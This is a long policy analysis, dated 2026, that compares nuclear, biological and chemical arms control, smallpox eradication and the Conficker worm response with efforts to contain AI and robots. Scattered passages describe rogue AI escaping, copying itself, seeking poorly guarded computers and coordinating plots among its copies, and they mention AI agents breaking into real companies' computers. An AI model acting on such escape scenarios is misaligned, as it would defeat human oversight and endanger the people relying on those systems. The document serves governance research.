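More encouragingly, the American government officially proposed a degree of international control that would have seemed naive a few years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the bomb's obvious power, the recent war, and campaigning by scientists. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. In 2021, five years before AI agents broke into the computers of real companies, they wrote that the risk of an AI accident was subtler and depended more on theory, whereas everyone had seen the bomb's danger at Hiroshima before the talks began.

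*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, finds that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One work it covers concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A plan for AI would probably meet the same suspicion if the country leading in AI proposed it.

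### The non-proliferation bargain

After the Baruch Plan failed, US President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes this as an exchange in which those countries would forgo nuclear weapons. Reactors spread to dozens of countries, which made a formal system of control more urgent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, became that system's inspectorate.

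The NPT, which took effect in 1970, divides countries into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested a bomb before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep theirs for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Most members gave up little by joining, because they had no bomb and no firm plan to build one, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build one either.

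The checks, called safeguards, work much like a bank audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they find. The IAEA uses a threshold called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form needed for a bomb, and enrichment means raising its share in the uranium.) For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

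missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

The amount of nuclear material that inspectors measure almost never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief could take enough for several bombs without the measurements revealing it. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent visits. They aim to notice a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material could be used fairly directly in a weapon. That is fast enough to catch a weapons programme that takes years, but much too slow to track down software that can copy itself in hours.

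Countries that export nuclear equipment also have their own rules. In 1974 India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members agree not to sell listed nuclear equipment unless the buyer accepts safeguards. The rules are voluntary, but they restrict access to the most important equipment because few countries can make it.

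### Nine nuclear states, and how the system failed

In 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine today. AFP's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

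The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. American and Soviet allies could rely on their protector's weapons, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear programmes. Many other countries could have afforded a bomb but never wanted one. Kennedy's warning may also have been too gloomy, because it was easier to count the countries that could build a bomb than to predict which ones would. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after giving up its bombs, and North Korea is the only country that joined and then built one.

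Before 1991, Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while appearing to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared, but it was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere, including in other buildings at a site they knew. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so exporters weren't watching for the equipment. Inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The suppliers then extended their rules to dual-use equipment. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test for traces of nuclear material.

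Inspectors did find a problem in North Korea, where their samples in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, accepted a freeze under a deal with the United States in 1994, left the treaty in 2003 after the deal collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the treaty still lets a member leave on three months' notice. Other governments had 14 years' warning before the test but found no effective response that they were willing to carry out.

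Private suppliers caused the third failure. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network used brokers in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia, whose owners said they didn't know what the parts were for. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network soon collapsed. The following year the Security Council required every country to control such exports and to stop private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. This is probably the closest of the three cases to an AI hiring people, because the network also split a dangerous job among firms in several countries.

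### The nuclear agreements in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over 15 years, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Russia had already suspended its part in the inspections after invading Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026).

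President Putin had offered to keep to the caps for another year. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*, report that Trump at first liked the idea but later called for a new treaty instead, and that his secretary of state insisted on including China. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so it has little reason to accept limits. The United States and Russia thus gave up a working limit on each other partly because it didn't bind China. Something similar could happen to an AI agreement between the United States and China if another country caught up.

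The NPT's members met in New York in April and May to review the treaty, and failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) says the chairman didn't name who had blocked it. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* blames references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States apparently insisted on. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also faults the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Negotiators had already cut a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The treaty remains in force, but many members doubt that the five will ever meet their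 obligations under it.

Iran has put more strain on the inspections. It is a member of the NPT and had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while insisting its programme was peaceful. The United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and American and Israeli airstrikes began a wider war on 28 February 2026. As of the conference, Iran had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. Bombing can delay a programme, but here it also left inspectors knowing less about the remaining material. The Soviet government had worried in 1946 that inspection would help an enemy choose targets. The enrichment plants bombed in 2025 had been under IAEA inspection, so other governments may conclude that openness to inspection offers little protection.

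Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons. It also says Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. That may be a small opening for negotiation, or Xi may just have been polite as the host. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Anews. The three-way declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, doesn't mention AI.

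### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear controls survived the spread of nuclear knowledge. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of an official American primer on the bomb, and spies supplied much more, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build large plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, stresses that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so obtaining 25 kg of uranium-235 requires processing at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and in practice more, because no plant extracts it all. Separating it can take thousands of centrifuges many months.

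A finished AI model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the inspectors could not detect a theft by comparing the closing stock with the expected amount.

AI needs advanced chips, which are also scarce and hard to make, and governments already control some sales of them. Inspectors could count chips much as they count uranium, because a chip, unlike a model, can't be in two places at once. Chip controls could help stop someone from building a powerful new AI, which takes an enormous number of chips. They would be less effective against an AI that has already escaped, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

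Better software reduces the number of chips needed to train an AI, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit set at 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 300 within five years to remain equally strict. Inspectors would also find it harder to tell innocent uses of chips and robots from dangerous ones. Fuel for most power reactors is below 5% uranium-235 and weapons material is usually around 90%, a difference that instruments can measure. But the same chip can run a shop's website assistant or a rogue AI.

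Countries may also find it harder to decide that they have enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, and they see no similar point for AI. Private companies also develop AI and already earn money from it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. A cap on AI would therefore take more away from more people than the NPT did.

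The biggest difference between a bomb and a rogue AI is that a bomb does nothing until someone gives an order. The NPT only has to influence governments, which have territory and trade to protect and usually respond to threats and rewards. A rogue AI might have no territory or trade to protect, and the government of the country where it was running might not know it was there. A treaty could still bind the people who own data centres and robot factories. Nuclear experience is therefore more useful for limiting what people build before an AI escapes than for catching one that already has.

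The NPT has also survived failures. Each new nuclear-armed state makes war more dangerous, but North Korea's bomb didn't make Japan's promise not to build one worthless, and it didn't produce more bombs by itself. Five countries beyond the original five have acquired nuclear weapons in about sixty years. The same rate of failure with AI would be tolerable only if governments could contain each AI that escaped.

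## Biological and chemical weapons: a treaty without inspectors and one with them

Nuclear inspectors monitor a few scarce materials that hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs. Germs and poisonous chemicals are much harder to monitor because thousands of ordinary businesses work with them. Governments have still banned both as weapons, with no exemption for the great powers. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectorate, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened in 1993, has a large one.

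### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Prior (2026) counts 189 members in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, and Israel, Egypt and Syria are among the countries outside the treaty. The United States had to change little to comply, because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969.

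The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories, worked alongside military laboratories to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Together they employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspectors nobody could have proved them wrong.

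In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. That year American scientists visited Sverdlovsk and began to map where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments lacked solid evidence of an enormous programme for about 15 years, and then got it from a defector. Even with UN inspectors in the country, Iraq hid most of its biological programme in the 1990s until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, as Coe and Vaynman recount.

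From 1995 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have added checks. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted occasional visits to them, and faced investigation if another member accused them. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials said the visits were unlikely to catch a country that was cheating, and could expose defences against germ warfare and drug companies' trade secrets. They also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive equipment.

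The visits could be both too weak and too intrusive, as these objections suggest. Someone who spends two days in a vaccine factory may well learn how the company grows its product without learning whether anyone there has ever grown anthrax. The other governments didn't go ahead without the United States, and nobody has revived the protocol since.

In 2022 the members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Its ninth session met in August 2026. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates moved closer to agreement on a body to review new science but stayed divided over trade. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales. Delegates had five days left to negotiate before a December deadline. The draft was in its seventh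 revision by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Any recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027, so inspectors are years away even if the talks go well.

### What chemical inspectors can and can't find

The CWC's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. Its work begins with declarations in which each member lists any chemical weapons it has, any factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. A country may keep at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard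 gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that plastics manufacturers now use in huge quantities.

In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site and compares its equipment, records and sometimes samples with the declaration. Challenge inspections are for suspected cheating, including at undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The accused country can't refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The host may cover sensitive equipment, or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. This compromise, called managed access, is meant to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

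No government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. An accuser with good intelligence might prefer not to reveal that it knew where to look.

Routine work achieved more. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The American share of the work cost roughly $40 billion. For the declared stocks, a British defence official was right to call the destruction of these weapons "one of the great success stories of international arms control" at a conference reported in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*.

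Verifying that a country has destroyed its declared chemical weapons does not rule out undeclared ones. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the nearly 40,000 tonnes it had declared. Six months later, in Salisbury, England, attackers put a nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died after handling the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denies involvement. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret.

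The CWC bans any toxic chemical held as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule, so the Salisbury attack was illegal. But inspectors work from the schedules, and members added Novichoks to them only after the attack. A murder also takes far less than a gram, too little for a check of factory records to detect. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over Salisbury and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

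Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine in several other attacks. The CWC's schedules of controlled chemicals don't include chlorine, because cities use it to clean drinking water. When Russia vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry into who was responsible, the OPCW's members voted to let its own investigators identify the attackers. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, three years after the last major attack. The inspectors had established what happened and, in most cases, who did it, but member governments couldn't agree on a punishment that would have mattered to a regime fighting to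 survive.

### Why biology is harder, and where AI and robots fit

A state preparing for chemical war needs tonnes of agent, and therefore a factory and a depot, but a biological programme can start with one vial because its material multiplies. With enough nutrients and tank space, bacteria that double every half hour could grow from a gram to a tonne in ten hours, or 20 doublings. The bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors rely on would be useless, since nobody could detect the loss of a gram. A cheat who expected inspectors could also destroy everything except one vial and start again after they left.

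Legitimate biology uses the same germs and tanks as weapons work, so even someone who can read a scientist's plans may not be able to tell what they are for. Prior reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use Claude for what looked like weapons research. Some involved grant applications for "gain-of-function" work, which gives germs new abilities. The company acknowledged that such research can also help prevent disease.

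Inspecting governments may also do little to stop individuals. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory. The scientist killed himself before any trial.

| | Germs | Toxic chemicals | AI models | General-purpose robots |
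|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space needed | A small laboratory | A laboratory for a murder, a factory for a war | A large data centre to train a leading model, far less to run a copy | A factory to build them, any building to keep them |
| Peaceful uses | Medicine, food, farming | Plastics, inks, clean water | Most work done on a computer | Potentially most manual work |
| Can a little become a lot? | Yes, in hours | No | Yes, wherever there is spare hardware | Not unless robots can run the whole supply chain |

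Robots are therefore closer to chemicals than to germs. Governments could require declarations from every factory above a certain output, and inspectors could count the robots leaving each one. The inspectors still wouldn't know how anyone would use the robots, and they have the same problem with chlorine.

AI models are closer to germs, at least once they are trained. An escaped AI may even be worse, because it could search for poorly guarded computers, whereas anthrax in a freezer stays there until someone takes it out. Insiders exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, but a plot run mainly by copies of one AI might have no insiders who wanted to talk.

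### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that countries build weapons so freely, even though agreeing not to would save both sides money, because the inspections needed to verify an agreement can themselves be dangerous. This is the transparency-security trade-off. They find fear of cheating an incomplete explanation, because a country could always dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect.

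Their model has two states. One might secretly arm, and the other can offer it a better settlement in return for not arming, or respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The game repeats over many periods. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the condition for deterring secret cheating simplifies to

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. The left side represents what a cheat stands to lose. S is the largest reward for good behaviour that the other side could offer. The cheat loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ.

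Suppose the reward is worth 5, the weapon 20 and the attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding each period, the other side needs to detect only about 11% of failed attempts to deter cheating. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the detection rate has to rise to 50%. Faster arming thus calls for much closer inspection, as does anything that makes violations harder to see, such as small equipment, many possible sites or dual use.

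A state can also safely accept only so much inspection. Inspectors may learn where its air defences are or how badly its army is equipped, and past some point the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that point came at a detection rate of 30%, only the slow armer in the example could get an agreement. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because deals so often need more inspection than is safe. Without this limit on safe inspection, a deal is always possible in their model, however great the temptation to cheat.

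In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the security office that hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. During the Cold War, the superpowers made some agreements they could check by satellite, and inspected each other only when the risk looked small. For their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators dropped a demand to inspect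 any site at any time. Instead, they proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

A sensor like that would be valuable for robots, if anyone could build one that recognised a dangerous machine. Coe and Vaynman also mention a cruder solution, in which the interwar powers would have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, but the powers would have lost their trucks and tractors along with their tanks. Similarly, a ban on general-purpose robots would be easier to verify than a ban on their misuse, but it would also rule out their civilian uses.

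The evidence from the three cases is limited. Their arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this shows only that the cases are important, and other causes were at work in each. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all is a question that comes before how to enforce an agreement. NIPP (2026), an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington has often been reluctant to act on violations for fear of ending the arms control process.

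The model fits the CWC fairly well. Most of the plants that inspectors visit routinely are private and hold few military secrets, and the inspectors work for an international body instead of a rival army. The BWC is probably consistent with the model too, even though states signed it with no inspections and little hope of catching cheats by spying. Coe and Vaynman exclude from the start any state that doesn't want the weapon, because such a state wouldn't arm even without a deal, and most of the BWC's members were probably in that position. The Soviet Union did want biological weapons, and it armed in secret, as the model predicts.

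### Do treaties change what states do?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the statistical research on whether treaties work. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. About 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

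*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It reports no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

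Poirier also says agreements among a handful of countries tended to have more effect than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because the members were already like-minded. This is a problem for any AI containment plan that depends on nearly every government.

However, a result of "no measurable effect" can mean that researchers haven't studied a treaty well enough. The review also converts outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour to a common statistical scale, so its average for security treaties is a poor guide to any one weapons ban. It doesn't show that inspections are useless either, because governments may insist on oversight mainly where they expect cheating, which could make inspected treaties look less effective than they are.

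A bigger difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. If 90 countries with no interest in a weapon sign a ban and the ten that want it stay out, every member complies, but the treaty has changed nothing. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing members with similar countries that didn't join, but they can't observe what a government privately intended, and they can disagree about how to make the correction. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins respond to a critic who had attributed much of an apparent treaty effect to this selection. They matched similar countries and still found a substantial effect.

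Selection could also explain part of the apparent benefit of enforcement, because governments that intend to comply have less reason to fear penalties. But Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences if they break them. That kind of selection would make the treaties look less effective than they are.

A treaty restricting robots would probably attract countries without a robot industry first, because they would give up almost nothing by joining. A hundred and fifty of them could sign without removing any machine that an AI might use. Exporting countries would lose sales, so their decision to join and accept penalties for cheating would be much better evidence that the treaty was working.

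## Smallpox and the Conficker worm: containing things that copy themselves

Arms control tries to change what governments decide. The campaigns against smallpox and Conficker had to stop things that spread by themselves, regardless of what governments had promised. The smallpox campaign eradicated the disease. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The campaign against it kept the worm's creators from using most of the computers they had infected, but the worm stayed on millions of them.

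### Why every country had to get rid of smallpox

The severe form of smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. Rich countries had eliminated it at home by vaccinating almost everyone, but they had to keep vaccinating because a traveller could bring it back. In 1970 an outbreak began in Iran, which didn't report it. The virus spread to Iraq, and in 1972 a pilgrim carried it from there to Yugoslavia, which hadn't had a case for more than 40 years. It infected 175 people there and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it.

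In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The members agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 they approved an intensified programme by only two votes. When the programme started in 1967, under the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, smallpox was still established in about 30 countries and infected 10 to 15 million people a year.

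The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in each affected country. If a patient would infect five others in an unprotected population, then with 80% immune the average patient infects only one (5 × 0.2), and the outbreak stops growing. But smallpox persisted in parts of India and Indonesia with higher coverage, because the people vaccinators had missed tended to live near each other. The size of these gaps mattered more than average coverage, as it does with weak links among countries.

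In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, so he used it in the villages around known cases. Transmission there stopped even though fewer than half the people had protection. The programme then adopted this approach, called surveillance and containment. Workers searched for patients, often by showing a picture of the rash at schools and markets. They isolated each patient, vaccinated the household, neighbours and recent visitors, and watched those people for rashes. In India more than 100,000 workers repeatedly searched about 100 million homes. Some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

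The method relied on smallpox spreading slowly. Patients seldom infected anyone before they looked ill, the people they infected fell ill about two weeks after they did, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually prevented the disease. A team that arrived several days late could still contain the outbreak.

### Cold War cooperation, and what it cost

The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine. The United States gave money and epidemiologists, and ran the campaign in 20 countries of West and Central Africa. An American drug company also let WHO use its two-pronged needle without paying royalties. With the needle, a vial of vaccine could vaccinate about four times as many people, and villagers could learn to use it in minutes.

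Neither superpower had to trust the other much, because laboratories elsewhere could test the Soviet vaccine and nobody had to inspect a military base. During the same years, Soviet military scientists were turning smallpox into a weapon. Eradication would make that weapon more dangerous, because countries that no longer feared the disease would stop vaccinating. The case shows that rivals can cooperate against a shared threat, but it gives little reason to think they will also stop competing over it.

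The programme cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep smallpox out, so the whole programme cost about as much as two years of that spending.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A laboratory leak in Birmingham, England, caused one more death the next year. WHO required at least two years of searching without a case before declaring a region free of smallpox. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's members accepted its finding in May 1980.

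Smallpox was an unusually easy target. Patients had an obvious rash, and survivors' scars showed searchers where the virus had been. The virus had no animal host in which to survive once people stopped spreading it. The vaccine was cheap, withstood tropical heat, and protected people for years after one dose. The virus also didn't plan, so a method that worked in Nigeria kept working elsewhere. Polio is harder to spot, since fewer than one in a hundred infected people become paralysed and most of the rest never know they had it. The campaign to eradicate it began in 1988 and still hasn't finished.

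### How Conficker took its orders

In October 2008 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that could let a program break into a computer without its owner doing anything. Conficker began exploiting the flaw less than a month later, on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm, reports that on 20 November one research institute's sensors recorded break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000 an hour. The worm got into hospital equipment and into the British, French and German armed forces.

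An infected computer did little except copy the worm and wait for instructions. To find them, it used the date to calculate 250 new internet addresses every day, all meaningless strings of letters with endings such as .com or .org, and tried them in turn. Defenders therefore couldn't cut off the instructions by blocking a single address. The worm's creators could do the same calculation in advance, register one of the addresses and put instructions there. Infected computers accepted only files that carried the creators' digital signature, so an outsider who registered an address first couldn't order the worm to delete itself.

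Researchers soon worked out the calculation and began registering the addresses before the worm's creators could. They pointed the addresses at their own servers, which recorded which computers were infected. At first a small company, Support Intelligence, registered 500 addresses a day for the first two versions of the worm, largely at its own expense. Continuing would cost thousands of dollars a day indefinitely, according to a Microsoft account reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* (2009). The same tactic had failed the previous autumn against Srizbi, a network of infected computers that sent spam. A security firm held Srizbi's addresses for about two weeks but couldn't afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

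The defenders therefore needed help from the registries, the organisations that manage each address ending and can block a name at no charge. The first version of the worm used five endings, all run by three companies. The second version added three more endings, including China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to help sooner than the defenders had expected. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees. On 12 February 2009 these firms and researchers announced what became the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's creators.

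### From 250 addresses a day to 50,000

Conficker's creators responded within weeks. In *Conficker C Analysis*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) describe a new version that they believe began spreading on 4 March. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day, with 116 endings from 110 national and other top-level domains. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with so many national registries, and it had less than a month to do so.

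Accounts differ on how many agreed. Microsoft says that all 110 cooperated, while The Rendon Group says the "vast majority" did and that a few thought blocking the addresses would break their countries' rules. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an ICANN chronology, reports that some registries refused to act without a court order. Even a one-day wait for an order could be too long, because the list of addresses changed daily.

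If one registry had refused to help, the worm's authors could have reached nearly every computer running the new version. Each computer tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, chosen at random, so a single address that the defenders missed would reach about 1% of those computers. But the addresses were spread across 116 endings, with about 430 for each. If one registry did nothing and the worm's authors bought all 430 of its addresses for that day, the chance that a given computer would try at least one of them was 1 − (115/116)^500, or about 99%. Buying that many addresses would have cost money and risked attracting attention.

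Nothing happened on 1 April. A week later the worm's creators sent out an update that put spam software and fake antivirus warnings on computers running the new version. The new version also let infected computers pass files directly to each other, so the creators didn't need an internet address to send the update. Some members of the group had suspected that the 50,000 addresses were mainly a way to keep them busy.

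### What the group achieved

The group did keep the worm's authors from controlling most infected computers, since most were still running the older versions, which couldn't share files this way. In March, it failed to register two or three addresses in time (The Rendon Group gives both figures). The worm's authors upgraded nearly a million computers in all. At the end of 2009, between five and thirteen million computers had the older versions, according to The Rendon Group, while Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million for all versions that October.

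It is harder to tell whether the blocking prevented an attack. Nearly everyone interviewed for the history thought it did, but they were judging their own work. Some also said a determined author would have found a gap, and according to the history, the worm's author didn't seem to try very hard. They may have wanted only to make money from fake antivirus software, or the publicity may have scared them off.

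The group never cleaned up the infected computers, and several members called this a complete failure. In *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million still infected six years later. National clean-up campaigns had no detectable effect. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of the infected machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another piece of malicious software. As many as 500,000 computers were still vulnerable to control by Conficker in 2019, according to *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019).

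Nobody has publicly proved who wrote the worm either. The American Scholar says Ukraine arrested 16 people for using Conficker to take $72 million from bank accounts, but that the people behind the worm remained elusive. In the PBS interview *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm*, the journalist Mark Bowden suggested that the FBI might know who they were but couldn't reach them because there is no global police force.

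### Money, governments and trust

Unlike the smallpox programme, the Conficker group had no budget or staff of its own. Companies donated servers and employees' time, registries absorbed their own costs, and many members worked nights and weekends. When The Rendon Group asked what would have helped, members suggested a paid staff of two or three people, and nobody asked for more than five. Their salaries would have been tiny compared with the possible damage, but no one was responsible for paying them. Members disagreed about whether they could have handled two such worms at once. One thought another criminal network, Zeus, had grown so large because everybody was busy with Conficker.

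Governments contributed little, with the important exceptions of China's cooperation and American funding for the institute that analyzed the worm. Several members complained that American agencies took information from the group and gave none back. The US government's computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, about six weeks after the list started. Even so, members disagreed about how much government help they wanted, and several feared that American leadership would make it harder to work with other countries.

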